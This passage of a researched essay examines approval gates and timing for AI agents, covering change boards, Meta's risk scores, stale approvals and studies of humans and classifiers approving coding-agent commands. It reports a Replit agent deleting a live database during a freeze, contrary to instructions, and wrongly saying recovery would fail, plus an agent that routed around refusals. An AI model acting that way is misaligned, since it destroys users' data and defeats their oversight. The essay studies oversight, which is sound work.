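Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey in which sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or failure rates. The evidence that boards slow releases is fairly consistent. There is no good evidence that they prevent failures, though these surveys could easily have missed a modest benefit.

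DORA's explanation is that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends automated tests and review by a colleague on the same team, and would keep boards for coordinating teams and making business decisions. This is a sensible way to judge whether a change is correct, but a colleague who knows the code may know no more than the author about a sale planned for Friday. Judging the timing still depends on someone passing that information on.

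### Holding back the riskiest changes

Meta has tried to work out which changes to hold back on sensitive days instead of stopping them all. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's method developed. At first the release team decided what could go live during a freeze, until there were too many changes to consider. Experts then listed parts of the code that were off limits, but the list relied on their impressions, needed constant updating and blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a sensitive file.

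Meta replaced the list with a statistical formula that scores each change using about a dozen predictors. These include the size of the change, how many files it touches, whether those files were involved in an earlier severe incident, and how many changes the author has made before. Meta holds back no changes on ordinary days, the riskiest 5% at weekends, the riskiest 10% in periods when the possible impact on users is medium, and the riskiest 50% when it is high, as around Black Friday.

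Abreu and colleagues tested the formula and several language models on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused a severe incident. The best language model was a fairly small one that Meta had trained on its own code and past changes. The table shows the share of the 305 harmful changes that each method would have held back.

| Changes held back | At random | Formula | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
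| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Both methods do much better than chance, but nearly all the changes they stop are harmless. At the 10% level, the language model would stop about 18,100 changes to catch 129 harmful ones. It would catch 42% of harmful changes and wrongly stop just under 10% of harmless ones. An engineer who reviewed everything it stopped would see about 139 harmless changes for each harmful one and could easily stop looking carefully.

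A false alarm does fairly little harm because it usually only postpones the change. The author can wait until Monday, make the change less risky or ask a manager for an exception. A harmful change that is postponed may still cause the same incident on Monday, but more engineers will be around to deal with it. The test used old data, so it shows which changes the models would have held back, not how many incidents they have prevented.

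Neither the formula nor the language model assesses timing. The formula's predictors don't include the date, the number of users or what other teams are doing, and the language model is given only the change's title, test plan and code. People decide in advance which periods are sensitive and how much risk to accept, and the score then determines which changes to hold back. Meta therefore doesn't depend on reviewers to remember, while reading code, that the date falls in a sensitive period such as Black Friday.

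Other companies are trying similar methods. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company, possibly Meta again, that has moved from holiday freezes to more flexible risk management. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes a model for Amazon's Prime Video, where the sensitive periods include live American football. The model flags risky changes, and engineers make the decision. Meta now relies more heavily on its own risk scores. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the scores also determine which low-risk changes can go live after an automated review alone.

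### A freeze that existed only as an instruction

Meta can enforce a freeze because its changes go through software that can block them. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur whose database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, could only tell the agent to stop. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

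Lemkin had also asked for something like an approval gate, but like the freeze, it was only an instruction in a conversation. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) reports that the agent was told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the data without doing so.

Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him this wouldn't work. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour.

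Masad offered a refund and announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. *Development and production*, in Replit's current documentation, confirms that published apps get their own live database. Separating the databases would probably have prevented the loss, since the agent was doing development work. But the separation protects live data all the time and doesn't enforce a freeze. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces one either.

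Once Lemkin declared the freeze, the platform could have suspended the agent's permission to alter the database until the freeze ended. This check would have been simple, since it wouldn't have depended on the agent's reason for deleting anything. Allowing exceptions is harder, because a freeze that nobody can lift would also block an urgent repair.

### When a correct approval goes out of date

A freeze often has a known start and end, but other conditions can change without warning while an agent waits for an answer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that can spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9.

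Suppose an agent asks to transfer 1 credit, and a manager has to approve the request. While she is deciding, another agent transfers 1 credit without needing approval, which brings the team's total spending to 10 credits. The manager then approves the first agent's transfer. If the system acts on her approval, the team will have spent 11 credits.

Each transfer was within the limit when a person or program checked it, so nobody has made an error of judgement. An ordinary database check for conflicting changes may not detect the problem either, because the two transfers take money from different accounts and conflict only through the shared limit. More expertise wouldn't help the manager unless she knew about the second transfer, and her screen may still show that the team has spent 9 credits.

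This can also happen without a human reviewer, if two automated checks run at nearly the same moment. Peng and Wu ran 256 transfers against a budget with room for only 50. When the system checked each transfer against a spending figure that came with the request, about 80 went through. When it ran the check and the transfer as a single step, so nothing could change in between, exactly 50 went through. Adding a reviewer can lengthen the gap between check and action from a fraction of a second to hours.

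### Reserving the budget or checking again

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate and used it to compare remedies. In one test, a transfer waited about a second for a simulated approval. Meanwhile, a competing transfer tried to use the same budget, and 16 unrelated transfers used other budgets.

| Remedy | Transfer awaiting approval | Competing transfer | Unrelated transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
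| Lock everything until the answer comes | Goes through | Waits, then fails | All wait |
| Check the budget again at execution | Fails despite the approval | Goes through | Go through during the wait |
| Lock only the shared budget | Goes through | Waits, then fails | Go through during the wait |
| Reserve the credit | Goes through | Fails at once | Go through during the wait |

Checking again is the simplest good option and keeps spending within the limit. But if the system refuses a transfer that the manager has approved, her time is wasted and somebody has to sort out the transfer. In a larger test with up to 64 teams, all the pending approvals became invalid when the system relied on checking again, but none did when it used reservations or locked only the relevant budgets. Peng and Wu designed the test to produce conflicts, so approvals would become invalid less often in ordinary use.

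Reservations can slow other work. With eight teams or fewer, all the unrelated transfers went through during the one-second wait. With 64 teams, only 12% went through, compared with 18% when the system checked again and 7.5% when it locked individual budgets. Peng and Wu attribute the low figures for reservations and locks to their prototype's overhead under heavy load, so a more efficient system might do better.

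A one-second wait is also too short to show the main practical drawback of a reservation. If the manager rejects the transfer the next morning, the team has been unable to use its last credit all night for no benefit. A company can make reservations expire after an hour, for example, but then it has to check the budget again if she approves the transfer after the reservation expires.

Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two existing tools in a simulation of 256 purchases, some of which needed approval. On average, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let through about 72 purchases, 59 of them valid. Omnigent let through about 108, 66 of them valid. MasuGate let through about 71, all of them valid. Peng and Wu set up the competing tools themselves and directed half of the demand at popular teams and items. The results therefore show that stale approvals can get past existing tools, but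 not how often this happens in real companies.

MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through the system, so an administrator who edits the database directly can still make an approval stale. Payments through an outside service are harder to protect, because the service can't take part in the same database transaction. Peng and Wu leave that problem for later work.

The engineer who approves server restarts would need both remedies. Her company can reserve a ten-minute slot on the server, like a release window, so that no other team releases a change during that time. But it can't control when customers place orders, so if she approves a restart at 4:50 and the agent acts at 5:10, software has to check the number of orders again at 5:10.

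To do that, the software needs a record of what her approval depended on. She might approve the restart only if no freeze is in force and customers are placing fewer than 20 orders a minute. A click on "Approve" records neither condition. If a condition no longer holds, the request has to go back to her, which adds to her queue and could cause the kind of backlog that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco.

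### Which facts about timing a machine can check

Software can check a fact about timing only if somebody or something has recorded it in a form the software can read. The facts relevant to a restart or a payment vary a lot in this respect:

| Fact | Where it is | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze or release window | A calendar | Refuse actions outside the permitted time |
| The remaining budget, stock or quota | A database | Reserve it or check it again at execution |
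| An open incident or a surge in orders | Live monitoring | Check it just before execution |
| A sale that marketing decided on this morning | Perhaps an email | Little, until somebody records it properly |
| A feeling that the service is behaving oddly tonight | An engineer's head | Nothing |

Facts can move up this table when someone records them. Every freeze begins with somebody's judgement that a certain period will be sensitive, and software can enforce the freeze once it is in a calendar. The marketing manager knows about the sale but will probably never see the request to restart the server. Giving her an easy way to block restarts for the afternoon would be more useful than asking an engineer who hasn't heard about the sale to approve each one.

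Some knowledge will go unrecorded, and neither the surveys of change boards nor the tests of Meta's models measure how often the reviewer has it. Records can also be wrong or out of date. If the company cancels a release but forgets to lift the freeze, the software will keep blocking urgent repairs until someone who knows about the cancellation overrides it.

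## Choosing when an AI should speak in a group chat

A change board judges a release and its date together, so its approvals are a poor measure of how well it judges timing. Timing is easier to test separately in a group chat, because researchers can fix the wording of an AI assistant's message and ask people only when it should appear. For example, if friends are planning a trip, a message listing hotel prices is distracting before they start discussing where to stay and useless after they have chosen a hotel.

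*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports PITCH, a test of when an AI should speak in a group chat. The standard of good timing came from the people who had been in the conversation.

### How participants marked the right moment

The 89 participants chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, about a research question or a trip or event they were planning. Afterwards they reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that would have helped, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. The researchers used a language model to remove phrases that gave away where a message belonged, such as "as you mentioned earlier".

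Each group member then marked an ideal turn for the message, meaning the chat entry it should follow. They also marked an acceptable window, from the first turn at which the message was relevant to the last at which it was still useful. They could instead say that the message shouldn't appear at all. Finally, they saw each other's choices and could change their own. The 35 conversations produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgements.

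A typical window covered six or seven turns of a 52-turn conversation. For 77% of messages, at least one turn fell inside every participant's window, but the whole group named the same ideal turn for only 30%. One participant's ideal turn fell inside another's window 67.7% of the time before they saw each other's choices and 76.1% afterward.

A message usually had a right period but seldom a single right moment. People agreed more when a message had an obvious trigger, such as somebody asking what the bus costs. Some disagreements arose because a message had two good places. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to it much later.

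### Deciding while the conversation unfolds

Participants saw the whole conversation when they chose, which a reviewer at an approval gate never does. Wang and colleagues therefore recruited outsiders online and showed them the conversations one turn at a time. At each turn, an outsider could send any of three waiting messages or continue. The analysis covers 192 placements by 56 people, who could earn a bonus for placing a message inside someone's window. Fifteen language models, in 28 configurations, took a similar test.

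| Who placed the message | On someone's ideal turn | Inside someone's window | Inside everyone's window, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Models, live (average) | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

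The outsiders chose a moment inside someone's window about twice as often as random choice would, but they still missed nearly half the time. Most of their misses were early. They sent 39.7% of their messages before anyone's window had opened, and the models sent 46.4% of theirs too early.

It is less clear that people are better at this than models. With 192 placements, the margin of error on the outsiders' 23.7% is about six percentage points either way, so their lead over the average model may be due to chance. An appendix to the paper gives 331 placements for the same percentages, but even that sample would be too small to rule out chance. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning switched on, chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, beating the outsiders. That score is the best of 28 results, so it is probably partly due to luck, but companies have since released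 stronger models.

### Not knowing the future and not having been there

The outsiders had not taken part in the conversation and did not know how it would continue. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' design how much each disadvantage affected the outsiders' judgments, because every participant judged with hindsight and no outsider did.

No model took part in the conversations, yet when models could read the whole transcript, their placements were acceptable to 76.8% of the group on average. Participants' own placements were acceptable to 76.1% of the other members. Being an outsider therefore seems to matter little for models that can read the whole conversation. But the whole-transcript test also changed the question from whether to speak now to which turn was best. This change may account for part of the improvement, since letting models see five later turns barely helped.

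The most important test for approval gates is missing. It would measure how well people inside a situation judge timing as it unfolds, but it would be hard to run with chat messages. A participant who reads the hotel prices to decide when the group should see them already knows the prices and will probably act on them.

*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, an older study by Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, compares judgments made without hindsight on either side. The researchers recorded four university administrators in their offices and asked them at random moments to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 to 5. Forty strangers then watched the 15 or 30 seconds before each rating and guessed the rating. They were right 30.7% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 29.4% of the time. When the researchers counted only whether the strangers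 could tell the worst moments from the rest, they were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% for always answering that a moment was not one of the worst.

The strangers also tended to overestimate how interruptible the administrator was. They rated her as more interruptible than she felt in 50.5% of cases and as less interruptible in 18.7%. The most confident strangers were no more accurate than the rest, and watching 30 seconds of video made them no more accurate than watching 15. A statistical model was more accurate, at 82.4%, using features that researchers had coded from the recordings, mainly whether anyone was talking or on the phone.

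The sample was only four administrators, and they may have used the rating scale differently. Still, the result suggests that watching a scene is a poor substitute for being in it. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) suggest, though they have not tested it, that an observer sees the scene but not what it means to the person there, such as whether a living room is her own or somebody else's.

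### What hindsight does to judgements of timing

The participants' choices are an imperfect standard too, because knowing how something turned out changes people's sense of when they could have known. In four experiments using videos and short stories, Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009, *Hindsight bias redefined*) asked people how likely an outcome was at particular points, both with and without knowledge of the ending. People who knew the ending were well aware that they had been uncertain earlier. The only bias the researchers found was that people were inaccurate about when the outcome had seemed to reach a given likelihood.

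PITCH participants may likewise have marked some turns as ideal when nobody could have known at that point that the message would be useful. If so, the outsiders could not have avoided some of their misses.

Someone checking yesterday's approvals faces the same difficulty. Knowing that a sale began at two o'clock helps her see that a restart at 2:05 was mistimed. But to judge whether the reviewer should have noticed, she needs to consider only what the reviewer could see at 2:05.

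### Why relevance passes for good timing

Of the models' live placements, 46.4% came too early and only 1.0% too late. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning behind decisions to send a message. In 92.8% of cases, the reasoning established only that the message fitted the current topic. In 7.0% it gave a reason for sending the message at that moment, and in 0.14% it addressed whether to wait.

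The last figure exaggerates the neglect because it covers only decisions to send, which leaves out cases where a model considered waiting and then waited. But the main finding is plausible. A message about hotels is relevant from the first mention of the trip, so anyone who sends it as soon as it is relevant, without comparing sending now with sending later, will usually be early.

Waiting can have value even when acting now would help. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents that act without being asked, calls this the option value of waiting. According to *ProActor* (2026), an agent that acts too early may lack the information to get the details right, but one that acts too late is no help. An agent that always waits for complete information will therefore miss chances to be useful.

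The live test also makes early mistakes more likely than late ones for any judge, because a judge can correct a wrong "no" at the next turn but can't take back a wrong "yes". Suppose the acceptable window opens at turn 25, and at each of the 24 turns before it a judge has a 3% chance of wrongly saying yes. The chance of avoiding a wrong "yes" on all 24 turns is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so even this careful judge will be early about 52% of the time.

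The same arithmetic applies to an agent that repeats a request after a refusal. The hypothetical reviewer of server restarts stops 75% of mistimed restarts. If the agent asks four times during a sale and each request goes to a different, equally good reviewer, the chance that all four refuse is 32%. Sending repeat requests to the same person, or showing each reviewer the earlier refusals and the reasons for them, would prevent much of the risk that repetition adds.

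If a restart request explains only the memory problem, the reviewer may make the same mistake of treating a relevant action as a timely one. She also needs to know what would get worse if the restart waited until tonight. Her company could require the agent to state this, and could add a "Later" button beside Approve and Deny to remind her that she can postpone the restart.

### Two studies that judged timing from events so far

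Two other 2026 studies asked people to rate timing from what had happened up to that point, which is closer to a reviewer's position.

In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used videos of people making coffee or simple food while a remote instructor guided them. For each of 79 remarks by the instructor, they picked six moments when the instructor could have made it. Three raters watched the video up to each moment and scored the remark's timing from 0 to 10. The wording of the remark stayed the same across all six moments.

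*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,000 responses from ten models in simulated everyday situations. The models could do nothing, send a reminder, or take actions such as making a payment or deleting a calendar entry. Twenty annotators decided whether each response was acceptable and, if they rejected an action, whether it was too early or too late.

| | PITCH | FLUID | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
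| **Who judged** | People from the conversation | Three of the researchers | 20 briefed annotators |
| **What they saw** | The whole conversation | The video so far | Events so far, and the result of the action |
| **Judgements per item** | Usually three | Three | One |
| **Agreement** | 76.1% inside another's window | 0.663 for one rater, 0.855 for the average of three (1 is perfect) | Not measured |

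The FLUID ratings suggest that people who can watch the scene can judge timing fairly consistently without hindsight. They also show the benefit of averaging several independent opinions, which isn't possible at an approval gate with one reviewer. But all three raters co-wrote the paper, so outside raters might agree less.

The same kind of event also called for a response in some cases but not in others. In the kitchen videos, the instructor needed to speak after only 12.9% of completed steps, compared with 65.9% in a second set of videos where people depended more on their instructor. An agent that gave the next instruction after every completed step would talk far too much in the kitchen.

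HALO's annotators judged 22% of all responses too early and 7.5% too late. This ratio partly reflects the design, since the researchers wrote every scenario to include a point where acting would be premature and chose which points to test. A greater weakness is that only one annotator judged each response, so nobody can tell how many verdicts a second annotator would have reversed. Hindsight may also have influenced the verdicts. The 20 responses in a scenario came at different points in the story, and the annotator who judged them all could have read later events before judging an earlier response.

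HALO offers some evidence that looking things up helps. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the model had read records or files first and 40.8% when it hadn't. Comparing responses at the same point in a scenario and allowing for differences between models reduces the gap to about nine percentage points, and the remaining gap is still only a correlation.

### What does not carry over to a deletion or a payment

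A chat message that arrives ten turns early is a small nuisance, but a deletion at the wrong moment can destroy data. People might take more care in judging a deletion than the outsiders in the PITCH study did for a bonus of up to two dollars, but the study can't show how much the extra care would help.

Timing is also easier to get right in chat because a message often has several good moments. Even a randomly chosen moment fell within a participant's acceptable window a quarter of the time. A payment, by contrast, may have only one short period in which it is right, or none. Participants rejected a message in only 44 of their 1,091 judgements, so PITCH hardly tests the ability to refuse, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

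Good timing is also judged by a different standard in a group chat. A message is well timed if everyone in the chat would have welcomed it at that turn. But three colleagues who agree that now is a good time to delete a database can all be wrong, because a backup may still be running. Pei and colleagues studied decisions more like the deletion, but their payments and deletions took place in simulated apps, and the annotators saw the result before they judged.

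The outsiders in PITCH were lay people reading strangers' conversations, and they lacked the practice and feedback people need to develop good intuition. An engineer who has run a shop's servers for years should know far more about her own service, though she may be an outsider to other departments' plans.

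## Programmers approving a coding agent's commands

Unlike the outsiders in the group-chat study, programmers who use coding agents usually work on their own projects and get plenty of practice answering approval requests. A coding agent writes and edits software and runs commands on the programmer's computer, some of which can delete files, publish private code or change a live database. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user by default before running most such commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated classifier would take over most of these approvals on its individual and team plans, and reported an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

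### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

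The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The decline may partly reflect which testers were still being counted, since those who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

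A company might hope that people would catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
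| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught six, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. If either a tester or the classifier could have blocked a command, the detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely more than the classifier achieved alone.

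### How far the result reaches

The experiment probably understates how well programmers protect their own work, because the testers had no stake in the code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product and built the classifier around its own view of which commands are dangerous. The experiment doesn't give a false rejection rate for either side.

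Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier did worse. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic included some of the 52 because an employee had refused the action, so people working on real projects do stop some dangerous commands. The classifier wrongly rejected 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

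In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant.

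These results are only indirect evidence about timing. The commands in the experiment were dangerous at any hour, and a tester could see this in the text, whereas a mistimed command to restart a server looks the same as a timely one. Someone who approves prompts without reading them will miss both kinds of problem, so the testers' low detection rate suggests that reviewers would often miss mistimed commands too. But an engineer who knows that a sale is on might refuse a restart that looks harmless to everyone else, and the experiment had no commands of this kind. The classifier's 89% doesn't apply to timing either, because the classifier can't block a mistimed command unless its input includes whatever makes the moment wrong.

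### What approval rates can and can't show

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the change boards, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if bad commands were rare. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which commands were bad.

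The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still receive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

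This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce more harm however carefully they read. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so a mode with more harmless sessions flagged would look safer than it was. Still, the figures show that manual approval doesn't reliably prevent serious harm in real projects.

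### Why people miss what they rarely see

Research on visual search offers a partial explanation for the testers' poor results. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images, such as a weapon in a simulated baggage scan. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The task was otherwise the same, so people missed more targets because targets were rare.

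Training doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are also less likely to notice hazards that have become rare. The effect also occurs when the target stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these searches with older vigilance studies, in which the target appeared only briefly. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and an approval prompt stays there until somebody answers it.

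Habit seems to be one cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly, before they have found a target that is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and consider drifting attention the main reason for the misses. Both habit and drifting attention could easily affect a programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row.

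The obvious remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe's team tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, and it also caused more false alarms. These failures are a reason to doubt the minimum review times that Shavit and colleagues suggested for approval gates, although reading a command is a different task from searching a picture.

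Rarity alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, since Wolfe's searchers missed only 30% of rare targets. The searchers knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, while the testers were trying to code and nobody had told them to expect a dangerous command.

People do much better when bad actions are common, as in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them professional programmers, supervised a simulated agent handling email, purchases and files. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of these seven, and that an automated reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan's experiment also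 differed from Anthropic's in other ways. Participants had practised on eight examples, read descriptions in plain language, and each had only 18 actions to check.

### Careful checking that still fails

Even people who are looking for mistakes miss many of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft studies of people checking an agent that looks things up and fills in forms on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

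In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

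The final study compared the original display with a new design that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. With 12 participants, all these estimates are very uncertain.

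According to the paper's averages, the new design did four percentage points better only because participants rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the old design. With each design, they saw 24 wrong answers and accepted 11, so the detection rate was 54% both times.

False reassurance may explain the higher confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported it as met. A tick on an approval screen would have the same weakness if the agent supplied it.

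Programmers show a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic tests. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

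Visible failures seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only until things went well again. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, they fixed it 12 out of 24 times. When one correct piece of code came in between, they fixed it 1 out of 11 times. These numbers are small. The programmers also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing the results of their first three tasks, perhaps because of the feedback or practice. Reviewers at a real approval gate rarely get such complete results.

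### Approving a plan or approving each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users seem to engage more with plans, but the gap doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in them. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, while a request to list the files in a folder gives her little to disagree with.

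Plans also give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a plan or a display of changes to a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of that study's 290 reports. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of those, and the prompt was uninformative in 31.

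Interviews suggest that experienced developers deliberately put their effort into planning. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent, split work into small pieces and reviewed the results afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. During review, several took the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, which is risky because agents sometimes depart from their plans.

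Another drawback of approving a plan is that the approval comes long before many of the actions and may be out of date by the time the agent reaches them. An engineer can judge from the plan whether a restart makes sense, but a person or program still has to check whether the timing is right when the agent is about to do it.

Survey evidence also suggests that programmers who review code carefully often don't review an agent's actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without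 close review than those who hadn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. These habits are sensible for spotting dangerous commands, but they offer little protection against a mistimed restart, because the request can be familiar and fit the task perfectly.

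Refusing a step can also fail to stop what the programmer objects to. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one command or a whole approach. An engineer who refuses a restart because of a sale needs a third option, which tells the agent that it may restart later but must not find another way to do so now.

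### Interrupting instead of approving

Some programmers let the agent run without approvals and step in when they see a problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

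Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data can't show which interpretation is right, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gives its user more reason to interrupt, even if she watches no more closely than before. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the beginning.

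The reasons for interrupting don't suggest that users are mainly guarding against harm. In 32% of cases they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose an imminent risky or destructive command.

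Watching an agent can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on websites designed to trick visitors, for example into sharing personal data. The supervised agent avoided the tricks more often than the agent alone, but people found supervising mentally tiring, and their attention narrowed, so they still fell for some of the tricks.

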